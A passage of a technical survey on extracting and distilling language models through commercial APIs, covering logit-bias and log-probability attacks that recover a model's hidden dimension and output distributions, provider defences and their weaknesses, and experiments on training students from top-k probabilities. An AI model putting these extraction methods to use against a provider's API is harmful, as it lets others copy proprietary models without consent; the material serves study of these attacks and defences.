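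The simplest defence is to remove logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues considered this effective because they knew of no method for recovering full distributions without it. But customers use logit bias to block unwanted words and to keep a model's output within a permitted set. Carlini and colleagues note that some also use it to imitate fine-tuning. One way is to measure how fine-tuning changed a small model's logits and add the same differences to a large model's.

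A provider could instead remove log-probabilities and keep logit bias. This would stop a copier from training on log-probabilities directly, but every customer who uses them would lose them too. It would not fully protect the distribution, because the search with emitted tokens would still work. Finlayson and colleagues think OpenAI was relying on the inefficiency of this search when it responded to the attack. They consider that insufficient, because someone who knows the model image needs to search for only about $h$ tokens per distribution instead of $V$.

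#### Block-lists

Carlini and colleagues also suggest replacing logit bias with a list of tokens that the model must not emit, which they write would prevent their attack. Customers could still ban tokens but could no longer promote them.

That is true only if the API calculates log-probabilities before it applies the list. Banning a token is the same as giving it an infinitely negative bias, and its probability then passes to the other tokens. If $p$ is the banned token's original probability, and $y_{\text{top}}$ and $y'_{\text{top}}$ are the top token's log-probabilities before and after the ban, then

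$$p = 1 - \exp(y_{\text{top}} - y'_{\text{top}})$$

In the toy model, banning "moon" raises the log-probability of "mat" from −0.44452 to −0.44019, and the formula gives 0.0043, the correct probability of "moon". As with a bias of −1, rounding hides the probabilities of very rare tokens.

A long block-list would leak more, because a user who could ban all tokens except five could use a top-5 API to get the exact differences between those five logits, then repeat this for the whole vocabulary. A provider can avoid both problems by reporting log-probabilities computed before the ban is applied, as OpenAI now does with logit bias.

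#### Allowing only one feature per query

OpenAI and Google chose a version of this defence, which preserves most uses of each feature and removes the cheapest attacks. It hurts customers who need both features together, such as a developer who wants log-probabilities for a few chosen tokens. For example, someone who has a model answer multiple-choice questions may want to compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D even when the model is more likely to start with "The". If the API returns the top 20 log-probabilities, the list will often include all four letters, but not always.

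A provider can enforce the rule by rejecting queries that use both features or by accepting them and reporting log-probabilities without the bias. The second option keeps existing programs running, but it can mislead developers into thinking that the bias has stopped working. In *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a forum member explained to one such developer that the bias had worked, because the model had answered "B" even though the listed log-probabilities were higher for "The" and "Option".

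#### Noise

Adding random noise to the logits would conceal the model's hidden dimension, $h$. The attack depends on the singular values dropping to almost zero after the first $h$. Because the noise differs for every token and prompt, it adds variation in all $V$ directions, and the drop disappears once the noise is as strong as the weakest real direction. Carlini and colleagues expect that enough noise would prevent the attack but also make the model less useful.

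Adding noise to the logits would be a weak defence against distillation. A random error of 0.1 in a logit changes the token's unnormalised probability by about 10%. An error of that size matters to someone measuring the last layer to four decimal places, but a student model trained on millions of positions averages most of it out. An attacker can also average out the noise by repeating the same query, unless the provider computes it from the prompt so that it is the same every time.

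#### Rate limits and detection

To find the hidden dimension $h$, the attacker needs at least $h$ logits for each prompt. A provider with a top-5 API could therefore allow at most $\tilde{h}/5$ biased queries per prompt, where $\tilde{h}$ is the largest dimension it wants to conceal. For a dimension of 4,096, the limit is 819 queries.

Carlini and colleagues see several problems with such a limit. It must not depend on the model's real $h$, or it would reveal the value it is meant to hide. The provider must keep a record of all queries. An attacker can spread queries over many accounts, so the provider would have to count them across all customers, which creates a privacy risk. 819 queries still reveal thousands of logits for a single position, far more than a student model is likely to need.

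Providers could also look for suspicious query patterns. To recover one distribution, an attacker must send the same prompt thousands of times with large biases on different tokens, which few ordinary customers would do. But Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often evaded similar detectors built for earlier attacks.

#### Changing the output layer

The attack works because the hidden dimension $h$ is smaller than the vocabulary size $V$. Carlini and colleagues consider a defense that splits the last layer in two, with a non-linear step between the parts. The middle layer has to be wider than the vocabulary, because otherwise the logits would still lie in a smaller subspace that the attacker could find. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the final matrix would need more than 10 billion weights, compared with 410 million for an ordinary output matrix with a hidden dimension of 4,096.

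An easier defense works on a model that is already trained. The provider adds extra columns to $W$, perpendicular to the existing ones, and feeds them random numbers. If the extra columns are small enough, they barely affect the model's predictions, but the attacker counts them as real dimensions. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768, though it doesn't hide the model's probabilities.

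Finlayson and colleagues point to architectures without a softmax bottleneck, including models that read and write single bytes. A byte has only 256 possible values, so such a model's hidden dimension can easily exceed its vocabulary size, and the model image then covers the whole output space. The provider would have to train a new model, though they expect it to avoid some problems that large vocabularies cause.

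A byte-level model would protect its last layer, but its full output distributions, which a student learns from, would be much easier to read. If an API returned the top 20 log-probabilities and its logit bias affected them, 14 queries would be enough to cover all 256 bytes.

#### Subtracting the maximum logit

Chen and Gong's attack finds the absolute level of the logits from rounding errors made when the server adds the bias. A provider can prevent this by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. In their example, the pairs (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) both become (0, −2). Any bias then has the same effect on both pairs, so the emitted token no longer depends on the original level.

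This costs almost nothing and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it offers no protection against distillation or against the recovery of relative logits.

### The case for keeping the features

Developers use log-probabilities mainly to judge how confident a model is. Dong gives the example of a program that classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." In the sample reply, "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, or a probability of 98%. A developer could accept any label with a probability above 90% and send the rest to a person.

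Dong also tested answers based on retrieved documents and found that the average log-probability was highest when the program had retrieved the right ones. It can therefore serve as a rough measure of whether the documents support an answer. A developer on OpenAI's forum had used log-probabilities this way and could no longer get the score after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

Without log-probabilities, a user can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, but this is expensive. When the true probability is 90%, 100 repetitions give an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. An API with log-probabilities provides the exact value in a single call.

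The case for logit bias is weaker than it was in 2024, because providers now offer other ways to constrain output. OpenAI lets developers supply a schema that the answer must match, and GPT-5.4 accepts a formal grammar for the text it sends to a developer's tools. Providers can offer these features without revealing any logits. But the features cannot replace small adjustments, such as making a word slightly more likely.

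Finlayson and colleagues give a different reason for keeping both features: the features let outsiders check on the provider. A customer who knows the model image can tell whether an update changed the model's last layer or only its other parts or a hidden prompt. In principle, the customer could also recognise an update made with LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method that changes each weight matrix in only a few directions. Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient test for this to future work.

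Comparing images could also reveal that a company is selling access to someone else's open model in breach of a non-commercial licence, even if the company uses a hidden prompt. A match is strong evidence that the models are the same, but a mismatch proves little because even slight fine-tuning changes the image.

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the benefits outweigh the harm to providers, partly because customers would have more reason to trust a company whose updates they can verify. They regard model copying and the recovery of hidden prompts as known threats that reading full distributions only makes more efficient.

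The last point is the least convincing, because efficiency can determine whether copying a model is worth the money. The evidence for audits is also limited. Finlayson and colleagues tested their method on published checkpoints of small open models, and did not use it to catch a provider making an unannounced change. An auditor of OpenAI's models would need log-probabilities that reflect logit bias, which OpenAI stopped providing in March 2024, or would have to pay for the much longer search.

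A customer can run a simpler audit, without logit bias, by sending the same prompts every week and comparing the top 20 log-probabilities. This would reveal that something had changed, but not which part of the model, and the customer would first have to measure how much the numbers vary from call to call. OpenAI says developers can also monitor changes to its system using a fingerprint in the API's replies, but this is not an independent check because OpenAI produces the fingerprint itself.

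A provider that allows this simpler audit cannot also keep the numbers from copiers, because a student can train on the same 20 log-probabilities.

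## Training a student on a truncated distribution

For each position in a text, a top-20 API gives a trainer 20 probabilities and, by subtraction, the total probability of the tail. Full-logit distillation needs a target for all $V$ tokens, so the trainer has to choose how to handle the other $V - 20$. Some common choices teach the student something false about the tail, while others leave it out of the training.

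### Losses for k probabilities

Let $A$ be the set of visible tokens, and let $P_A$ and $Q_A$ be the head masses of the teacher and the student on that set. One common method rescales the teacher's visible probabilities to sum to 1 and sets all the others to zero:

$$\tilde p(v) = \frac{p(v)}{P_A} \;\text{ for } v \in A, \qquad \tilde p(v) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

If the student keeps its full softmax, the gradient on each logit is $q - \tilde p$. For a hidden token this is $q$, so every training step pushes the logit down. The student learns to give the tail no probability and the visible tokens too much. Nie and colleagues' small mathematics teacher had a mean head mass of 0.82 at $k$ = 20. At that head mass, every visible token's target is 22% too high, so a token with a probability of 0.41 gets a target of 0.50. At a head mass of 0.98, the targets are only 2% too high.

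Training on the original probabilities without rescaling them still gives the student the same overstated distribution. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* derives the gradient of this loss as $P_A\,q(v) - p(v)$ for a visible token and $P_A\,q(v)$ for a hidden one. Both are zero only when $q(v) = p(v)/P_A$ for visible tokens and $q(v) = 0$ for hidden ones.

The trainer can also rescale the student's probabilities over $A$, to $\tilde q(v) = q(v)/Q_A$, and minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\tilde q)$. This loss depends only on the ratios between the visible tokens' probabilities and has no gradient on the hidden tokens' logits, so it doesn't push the student's tail mass towards zero, but it doesn't constrain it either. Khanbayov and Kurban give an example with twelve tokens, four of them visible, in which teacher and student start out identical with a tail mass of 0.20.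 Lowering the student's four visible logits by log 6 raises its tail mass to 0.60. The loss remains zero, although the full KL divergence is now 0.335 nats.

*Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* splits the full divergence into three parts, which show what each loss omits:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = P_A\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\tilde q) + (1-P_A)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tail}}\,\|\,q_{\text{tail}}) + \left[P_A\log\frac{P_A}{Q_A} + (1-P_A)\log\frac{1-P_A}{1-Q_A}\right]$$

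The first part compares the ratios within the head, the second compares the ratios within the tail, and the bracket compares the two head masses. Rescaling both distributions keeps only the first. A user of normalised log-probabilities also knows $P_A$ and can add the bracket, which amounts to treating all hidden tokens as one extra class:

$$\sum_{v\in A} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + (1-P_A)\log\frac{1-P_A}{1-Q_A}$$

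*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a loss of this kind with teacher and student swapped. The loss then lacks only the teacher's division of the tail among the hidden tokens. The gradient raises or lowers all hidden tokens by the same proportion of their current probability, as if the trainer had divided the tail in proportion to the student's own probabilities.

Another option is to guess the hidden probabilities. Dividing the toy model's tail of 0.123 evenly gives "floor", "roof" and "moon" 0.041 each, for a KL error of 0.047 nats. Suppose a public base model gives the three tokens 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. Scaling these to sum to 0.123 reduces the error to 0.003 nats. An even split is much worse with a real vocabulary. At a tail mass of 0.18, a student that had learned the even split would emit a more or less random token about once every six tokens.

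The table applies these losses to the half-trained student from the first section, which gives the five tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The API shows only "mat" and "sofa". A positive gradient lowers the token's logit.

| Token | All teacher probabilities | Only the teacher rescaled | Both rescaled | One extra class | Tail filled evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | −0.141 | −0.231 | −0.106 | −0.141 | −0.141 |
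| sofa | +0.064 | +0.031 | +0.106 | +0.064 | +0.064 |
| floor | +0.013 | +0.100 | 0 | +0.038 | +0.059 |
| roof | +0.018 | +0.050 | 0 | +0.019 | +0.009 |
| moon | +0.046 | +0.050 | 0 | +0.019 | +0.009 |

If the teacher wrote the text, the emitted token provides further information about the tail. The trainer can use the exact probabilities for the visible tokens and add the ordinary text loss whenever the emitted token $y$ is a hidden one:

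$$-\sum_{v\in A} p(v)\log q(v) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[y \notin A]\,\log q(y)$$

The teacher emits each hidden token $v$ with probability $p(v)$, so the loss is an unbiased estimate of the full cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant. The estimate is noisy only in the tail. It requires the API to sample at a temperature of 1 without excluding unlikely tokens.

The trainer also knows that no hidden token is more likely than the last visible one. A ranking constraint penalises the student for giving a hidden token a higher logit than the last visible token. The constraint would teach the toy student nothing, because that student already satisfies it, but it can correct a student that has put a lot of probability on one wrong token.

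Nie and colleagues trained students with 1 to 100 visible tokens per position. With a plain top-$k$ loss, the KL divergence from the teacher fell from 3.15 nats at $k = 1$ to 0.69 at $k = 100$. A loss that added ranking terms and constraints on hidden tokens reached 0.36 with only 10 tokens and 0.40 with 100. The choice of loss mattered more than a tenfold increase in $k$. Because the two losses differed in several ways, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints.

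### What truncation costs

Experiments give conflicting estimates of how much truncation harms the student, partly because they measure different things. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained students of 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters from teachers of 546 million to 7.75 billion, with a vocabulary of 32,768. Keeping only the top 128 tokens raised the validation loss by 0.11 nats compared with using the full distribution. That means the student's typical probability for the correct next token was about 10% lower, even though 128 tokens is six times as many as OpenAI returns. Keeping just enough tokens to cover 90% of the probability raised the loss by 0.13 nats.

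Truncation did less harm when Khanbayov and Kurban trained Llama-3.2-1B to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was 12.15 with the top 256 tokens and 11.65 with the full vocabulary, a difference of 0.04 nats in average loss. For two pairs of Qwen3 models, the top 1,024 tokens gave slightly better results than the full vocabulary. Khanbayov and Kurban could not establish why, but the Qwen3 teachers had the least probability outside the top 1,024 tokens of the five teachers they compared.

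They also tested whether the student's tail drifts when the loss excludes it. After 500 steps of training on the top 256 tokens, with both distributions rescaled, the Llama student had a tail mass of 0.078, compared with 0.047 for a student trained on the full vocabulary and 0.022 for the teacher. The extra probability was mostly on short, common word fragments such as "re" and "un". Adding the ordinary next-token loss reduced the gap between the two students to about a quarter of its original size.

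*Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* reports by far the most favourable result for small $k$. In it, NVIDIA researchers distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B on 536,258 chat examples containing 906 million training positions, and varied $k$ from 15 to the full vocabulary of 151,936. They scored the students on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 knowledge and reasoning questions. The full-vocabulary student answered 47.4% correctly and the top-15 student 47.7%. No value of $k$ changed the average score by more than about 0.3 percentage points. The researchers also found no loss at $k$ = 15 when they distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-4B or trained on answers without reasoning.

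However, every distilled student scored lower than Qwen3-1.7B had before training. The researchers attribute this to the training texts, since the full-vocabulary student declined as well. Truncation did not lower the scores further, but the experiment provides little evidence about how much of a new skill a student can learn from 15 tokens. The student's divergence from the full teacher distribution also increased at the smallest values of $k$. This did not affect the scores because the students answered by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so depends only on the top of the distribution.

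A small $k$ can also leave out rare tokens that the student needs. Qwen3 models mark the end of their reasoning with a special token, and in early runs with few tokens per position, students often never produced it. The researchers therefore added Qwen3's opening and closing reasoning tokens to the target at every position. They also distilled the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano into the 9-billion one. With the top 131 tokens, the student matched full-vocabulary training to within 0.4 percentage points, but with 26 or 13 it failed to close its reasoning, so they could not score it. An API user with 20 tokens per position could have the same problem and would have no way to look up the missing token.

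In an auxiliary test in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, students generated similar answers whether the researchers rescaled both distributions or neither. Truncation works less well in other training set-ups. *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that, in preliminary runs, a module added to a transformer did not converge reliably when trained on truncated targets, but did when trained on the full vocabulary.

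The choice of student can matter more than $k$. When Khanbayov and Kurban distilled Qwen3-8B using the top 64 tokens, the student with 1.7 billion parameters ended with a KL divergence of 0.43 nats, and the one with 0.6 billion ended with 0.83. Raising $k$ to 1,024 lowered the smaller student's divergence only to 0.73.

### Why trainers who hold the weights also truncate

A trainer who has the weights can compute every logit, but storing them all takes a lot of space. A Qwen3 model produces 151,936 logits per position, which take up 304 kilobytes at two bytes each. Khanbayov and Kurban count six bytes for each token in a truncated record, four for its identity and two for its value. The table shows storage at these sizes for Qwen3-8B, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096.

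| What the trainer stores | Bytes per position | One billion positions |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | 303,872 | 304 terabytes |
| The hidden vector | 8,192 | 8.2 terabytes |
| 256 tokens | 1,536 | 1.5 terabytes |
| 20 tokens | 120 | 120 gigabytes |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training four models on truncated teacher distributions, each with between 2 and 14 trillion tokens of text and images. At each position, the company sampled 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000 according to the teacher's probabilities, set the targets for all other tokens to zero, and rescaled the targets for the sampled tokens to sum to one. For the largest model, storing every logit would have taken about 7.3 million terabytes. Storing 256 samples per position, at six bytes each, would have taken about 21,500 terabytes.

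NVIDIA's researchers stored Qwen3-4B's top 15 logits, plus those of the two reasoning tokens, in 116 gigabytes. Storing all the logits for the same positions would have taken 275 terabytes. Because the teacher no longer had to run during training, each step took 38% less time. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) also kept only the top-$k$ logits to save storage when distilling during continued pre-training. An earlier method, *FIRST* (2024), used only five tokens per position because these usually held more than 95% of the probability.

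These trainers can choose which values to keep, while an API user gets only the tokens the teacher ranks highest. A trainer can sample tokens at random from the teacher's distribution, which gives tail tokens a chance of being recorded. If each token's target is its frequency in the sample, the targets equal the full distribution on average. A sample of 50 tokens from the toy model would usually miss "moon" and occasionally give it a target of 0.02, but its average target over many such samples would be the correct 0.004.

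Sampling tokens and then rescaling their original probabilities, as Google DeepMind describes, gives a biased estimate. The likeliest tokens enter almost every sample, and rescaling then inflates their probabilities. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* explains that removing the bias requires correcting for each token's chance of selection. In an auxiliary test without that correction, the paper reports no systematic advantage for sampled tokens over the top $k$ on MMLU-Pro.

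Storing the hidden vector avoids the choice, because multiplying it by the output projection matrix recovers all the logits. For Qwen3-8B, the vector takes about a thirty-seventh of the storage that the logits would. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses this method to distil from several teachers over the full vocabulary. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek wanted to avoid the noisy gradients and instability that it attributed to single-token estimates, which take fewer resources.

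### On-policy distillation

So far the student has learned from text it did not write. When it writes its own answers, its first mistake can lead to a passage unlike anything in its training data, and it has not practised recovering. On-policy distillation therefore trains the student on its own text. The student answers a prompt, the teacher computes its next-token distribution at every position of that answer, and training moves the student's distributions towards the teacher's.

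The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{v=1}^{V} q(v)\,\big(\log q(v) - \log p(v)\big)$$

Reverse KL divergence weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's, so the penalty is largest when the student assigns high probability to a token that has low probability under the teacher. The trainer therefore needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's most likely tokens, which may not be in the teacher's top $k$.

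The version that needs the least data from the teacher uses one teacher log-probability per position, that of the token the student wrote. *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) notes that $\log q(y) - \log p(y)$ equals the reverse KL divergence on average, because the student drew $y$ from $q$. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) calls this single-token version the most widely adopted variant. A single number per position gives a noisy gradient, which is why *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used the top $k$ instead.

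*Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of on-policy distillation. The first used only the sampled token. The second used the student's 16 most likely tokens, with both distributions rescaled. The third used the same 16 tokens without rescaling and added the sampled token when it was not among them, which makes the gradient correct on average. The students trained for two epochs on mathematics problems. The table gives their average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored 47.7% on the same tests.

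| Student | Before training | Sampled token | Top 16, rescaled | Top 16 and sampled token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.7% | 24.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% |

Training on sixteen rescaled probabilities was hardly better than training on one. The third version did much better, but it differs from the second in two ways, having an extra token and no rescaling, so the table does not show which change mattered more. Meng and colleagues did not test the full vocabulary because of the cost.

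The student's top few tokens can cover nearly all of the teacher's probability. *SWE-OPD* (2026) distilled Qwen3.6-27B into Qwen3.5-9B on programming tasks. Late in training, the student's top 4 tokens held 98.4% of the teacher's probability, and its top 128 held 99.97%. Coverage may be lower early in training or with a weaker student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which uses the student's top 16 tokens, points out that the loss never directly raises the student's probability of a token the teacher favors outside that set.

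Using the teacher's top $k$ has a different drawback. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the student's tail mass grew steadily during training when $k$ was 64 or less and the teacher was much stronger. This growth did not occur with the student's own top $k$. Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen3-0.6B on-policy with the top 100 tokens of Qwen3-8B. At positions where the teacher's distribution was most spread out, the KL divergence was 4.03 nats, compared with 0.59 with the full vocabulary. At the other positions, it was 0.45 compared with 0.42. Their experiment used forward KL and no other loss that could have constrained the tail.

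Probability mass can also be a poor guide to what a student needs. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (2026) studied students that learn to call software tools from a teacher whose API returns 32 tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban cite its finding that truncation dropped tokens that decided the tool call, even though the visible tokens held 99.99% of the probability.

Reverse KL also needs a correction if the trainer sums its terms over only the teacher's top $k$ tokens. For student probability $q$ and teacher probability $p$, the derivative of $q\log(q/p)$ with respect to $q$ is $\log(q/p) + 1$, which is zero at $q = p/e$. The sum is therefore smallest when the student gives each top-$k$ token about 37% of the teacher's probability and moves the rest to tokens outside the top $k$. *MOPD* (2026) adds $p - q$ to each term, which changes the derivative to $\log(q/p)$ and moves the minimum to $q = p$.

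#### The API feature it requires

On-policy distillation needs an API that returns log-probabilities for text the user supplies. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (2026) describes a server that does this for open models. The trainer sends the server the student's answer and gets back token IDs and log-probabilities for each position. This works with a 235-billion-parameter teacher, which is too large to share the student's hardware.

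A commercial API normally returns log-probabilities only for the tokens its own model generates. Since OpenAI stopped allowing echo with log-probabilities, the trainer has had to send a separate query for every token of the student's answer. The API must also let the trainer supply the beginning of the model's answer, or the teacher will not continue from the student's text.

An API that returns only the teacher's top 20 tokens may omit the token the student chose. The user then knows only that the teacher's probability for it is no higher than that of the twentieth token. The missing values are often those for the student's worst mistakes. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.3, the teacher gives it 0.000001, and the teacher gives the twentieth token 0.001. The correct penalty is ln(0.3/0.000001), or 12.6. Substituting 0.001 for the missing probability gives 5.7, which pushes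 the student in the right direction but less than half as strongly.

### Teachers and students with different tokens

All these losses compare probabilities for the same token at the same position, so the teacher and student have to split text into tokens the same way. Small vocabulary differences are easy to handle. Gemma-3-4B has 64 more output slots than Gemma-3-1B, nearly all of them unused. When *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) distilled the 4B model into the 1B model, it rescaled the teacher's distribution over the shared vocabulary and rejected any training token outside it.

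Models from different developers often split the same word into different tokens. If the teacher has a single token for "sofa" and the student splits it into "so" and "fa", the student has two positions where the teacher has one. The student's second distribution has no counterpart in the teacher's output, and the probability of "so" in its first also covers words such as "song" and "soil".

One remedy compares spans of text that begin and end in the same place for both models. The probability of a span is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the student gives "so" 0.4 and then "fa" 0.6, it gives "sofa" 0.24, close to the toy teacher's 0.236. An API user can do this easily when the student splits the word. When the teacher splits it, the API shows the probability of "fa" only if the teacher emitted "so". For every alternative that the teacher did not emit, the user has to append the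 first piece and send another query.

Another remedy is to compare sorted probabilities, the teacher's highest with the student's highest and so on, regardless of which tokens they belong to. This works with top-$k$ lists and needs no common vocabulary, but it can reward the wrong answer. A student that gave "sofa" 0.641 and "mat" 0.236 would match the toy teacher's top 2 perfectly. Trainers can reduce this risk by matching identical tokens directly and sorting only the rest.

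Some software supports distillation between models with different tokenizers. Hugging Face designed its GOLD method to work with any teacher and student, and the survey of on-policy distillation lists KDFlow as another option. A trainer can instead give the student the teacher's vocabulary, if it is public, but must then retrain the student's input and output layers. Text distillation needs neither approach, because the student's tokenizer can split the teacher's text into tokens the student uses.

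## Top-k, full-logit and text distillation compared by experiment

A copier who requests log-probabilities from an API also gets the teacher's text, so the practical question is how much the log-probabilities add to that text. Nie and colleagues trained students on top-k log-probabilities, on all the logits, on text, and on text and logits together, and measured how much of the teacher's skill each student acquired.

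Their teacher was again the Qwen3-0.6B mathematics model. Training on 7,473 GSM8K problems with worked solutions had raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. Every student started from the same base model as the teacher, with identical initial weights. The researchers scored the students on 500 test problems with greedy decoding and averaged the results over three random seeds.

### How much skill each student acquired

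Nie and colleagues call the share of the teacher's added ability that a student acquires its private value recovery (PVR). If $a_S$, $a_B$ and $a_T$ are the accuracies of the student, the base model and the teacher, then

$$\text{PVR} = \frac{a_S - a_B}{a_T - a_B}$$

The student that learned from full logits on GSM8K questions scored 26.9%. It gained 22.9 points over the base model, 56% of the teacher's 40.6-point gain.

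The table gives the main results. The KL divergence from the teacher is an average over held-out passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| What the student learned from | Training text | KL from teacher (nats) | GSM8K accuracy | Ability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | WikiText | 1.037 | 7.4% | 8% |
| Top k, plain loss | WikiText | 1.183 | 15.3% | 28% |
| Top k, loss with ranking terms | WikiText | 0.414 | 6.9% | 7% |
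| All logits | WikiText | 0.032 | 10.2% | 15% |
| Top k | GSM8K questions | 0.016 | 8.8% | 12% |
| All logits | GSM8K questions | 0.010 | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 solutions by the teacher, text only | GSM8K | 0.48 | 43.0% | 96% |
| Teacher's solutions and logits | GSM8K and WikiText | 0.39 | 45.7% | 103% |

On GSM8K questions, distilling from all the logits instead of the top k raised recovery from 12% to 56%. Training on the teacher's written solutions, without any probabilities, raised it to 96%.

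The top-k result is weaker than it looks, because the top-k student recovered 12% and the student trained on Wikipedia without a teacher recovered 8%. Their accuracies differ by 1.4 points, or seven problems out of 500. One of the three top-k runs scored 7.2%, below the no-teacher average.

The no-teacher student's gain from 4.0% to 7.4% probably came from a change in how it wrote its answers, since it is unlikely to have learned school mathematics from Wikipedia. Some of the teacher's gain may have come from this too. GSM8K solutions end with a marker followed by the answer. The scoring program looks for that marker and, if it is missing, takes the last number in up to 256 tokens of output. A base model that solves a problem and then keeps writing could therefore be marked wrong, and a few examples of the format would fix this. Models easily learn a format from text, which may be partly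 why 2,000 solutions were enough.

### Matching the distribution without acquiring the skill

The most puzzling result is that a student's closeness to the teacher's distribution hardly predicted how much ability it recovered. The student that matched full logits on Wikipedia had a KL divergence from the teacher of 0.032, 97% lower than the no-teacher student's 1.037, but recovered only 15% of the added ability. The student trained with the plain top-k loss was further from the teacher than the no-teacher student was, yet recovered 28%. The text student recovered almost all of the added ability, although its divergence was nearly fifty times that of the best full-logit student.

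Much of this is because the researchers measured KL divergence only on Wikipedia passages. A student can match a mathematics teacher model's predictions on that text without being able to do mathematics. The text-distilled student was trained on solutions, and its predictions on Wikipedia diverged from the teacher's, but it lost none of the ability that GSM8K tests.

The gap that the students closed may also have been partly artificial, because training the no-teacher student on Wikipedia, which the teacher had not trained on, could have moved it away from the teacher. The two students trained only on GSM8K questions ended up within 0.016 nats of the teacher on Wikipedia, closer than the student that was trained to match the teacher there. The base model was therefore probably close to the teacher on Wikipedia before this training. Nie and colleagues treat the KL values of the two question-trained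 students as a check for drift and put more weight on the recovery figures.

Even when measured on the right text, KL divergence can be a poor guide to what a model writes under greedy decoding. The toy teacher gives "mat" 0.641 and "sofa" 0.236. A student that gives "mat" 0.98 and each of the other four tokens 0.005 has a KL divergence of 0.94 nats from the teacher, but it still writes "mat", as the teacher would. A student that gives "mat" 0.430 and "sofa" 0.447 and matches the teacher on the rest has a divergence of only 0.11 nats, but it writes "sofa". One such error in a hundred positions would add only about 0.001 nats to the average, but if that position held a number in a calculation, the final answer would probably be wrong.

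The plain top-k loss produced students like the overconfident one. With 20 visible tokens, its student matched the teacher's top token at 81.0% of positions. The student trained with ranking terms matched it at only 75.9% but had a much lower KL divergence. The same pattern appeared when Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Wikipedia text and used it as the teacher. The plain top-k student matched the teacher's top token at 80.4% of positions and the full-logit student at 78.1%, but the plain top-k student's KL divergence was 1.065 nats, compared with 0.148 nats for the full-logit student.

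That advantage disappeared when the student was smaller than the teacher. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher and Qwen3-0.6B as the student, every method, including training without a teacher, gave about 68% agreement on the top token. The plain top-k loss raised the KL divergence from 0.559 to 1.454 nats, while full logits lowered it to 0.512. This test did not measure skill.

### What the 12% figure applies to

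The students trained on logits for GSM8K questions learned from the teacher's predictions for the words of each question, such as which word might follow "She sold half as many". Their training data contained no solutions, and so none of the steps that show how to solve a problem.

An API like OpenAI's returns log-probabilities for the tokens the model generates but not for the prompt. A copier who sends a GSM8K question gets a written solution with 20 log-probabilities at each step. Nie and colleagues accept that their limit does not cover this case. A user can obtain the whole solution by repeatedly querying the model and appending the sampled token, so they count such access as equivalent to text generation. The 12% figure applies to a copier who has the log-probabilities but does not collect the answers.

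Full logits on questions alone gave the student 56% of the skill, which is surprising. A likely explanation is that the student started with the weights the teacher had before fine-tuning, so the changes that make it match the teacher on questions may resemble those that fine-tuning made and therefore also help with solutions. The large gap between the two students could arise because full logits reflect all 1,024 dimensions of the teacher's hidden vector, while 20 log-probabilities constrain at most 20.

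Someone copying a commercial model does not have its starting weights. Nie and colleagues think their setting probably gives an upper bound on how well copying from prompts alone works, and they leave open whether their results hold for other model sizes and families. If the explanation above is right, starting the student from a different model would reduce both the overall recovery and the advantage of full logits over the top k.

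The choice of loss also affects the comparison, because the full-logit student trained with DKD and the top-k student with a loss that rescaled the visible probabilities. A student trained on Wikipedia with the plain top-k loss recovered 28%, more than twice as much as the top-k student trained on the relevant questions. Someone copying the model would use whichever method worked best, so 28% is the better estimate of how much they could recover from top-k log-probabilities in this experiment.

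On programming, top-k and full-logit training performed about equally well. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 374 short Python exercises from the MBPP set, which raised the share of problems it solved from 2.0% to 29.0%. Students trained on the top 20 tokens recovered 46% of that gain, students trained on all logits recovered 44%, and students trained on text again recovered all of it. The difference between top-k and full-logit training is about one problem in the 200-problem test, far less than the variation between seeds.

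Nie and colleagues conclude from two small experiments on one 0.6-billion-parameter model that mathematical reasoning needs worked solutions while code depends on them less. They may be right, but the experiments are too limited to establish this. The results do support the narrower conclusion that hiding all but the top k log-probabilities offers little protection if the copier can read the answers.

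### Testing what log-probabilities add to text

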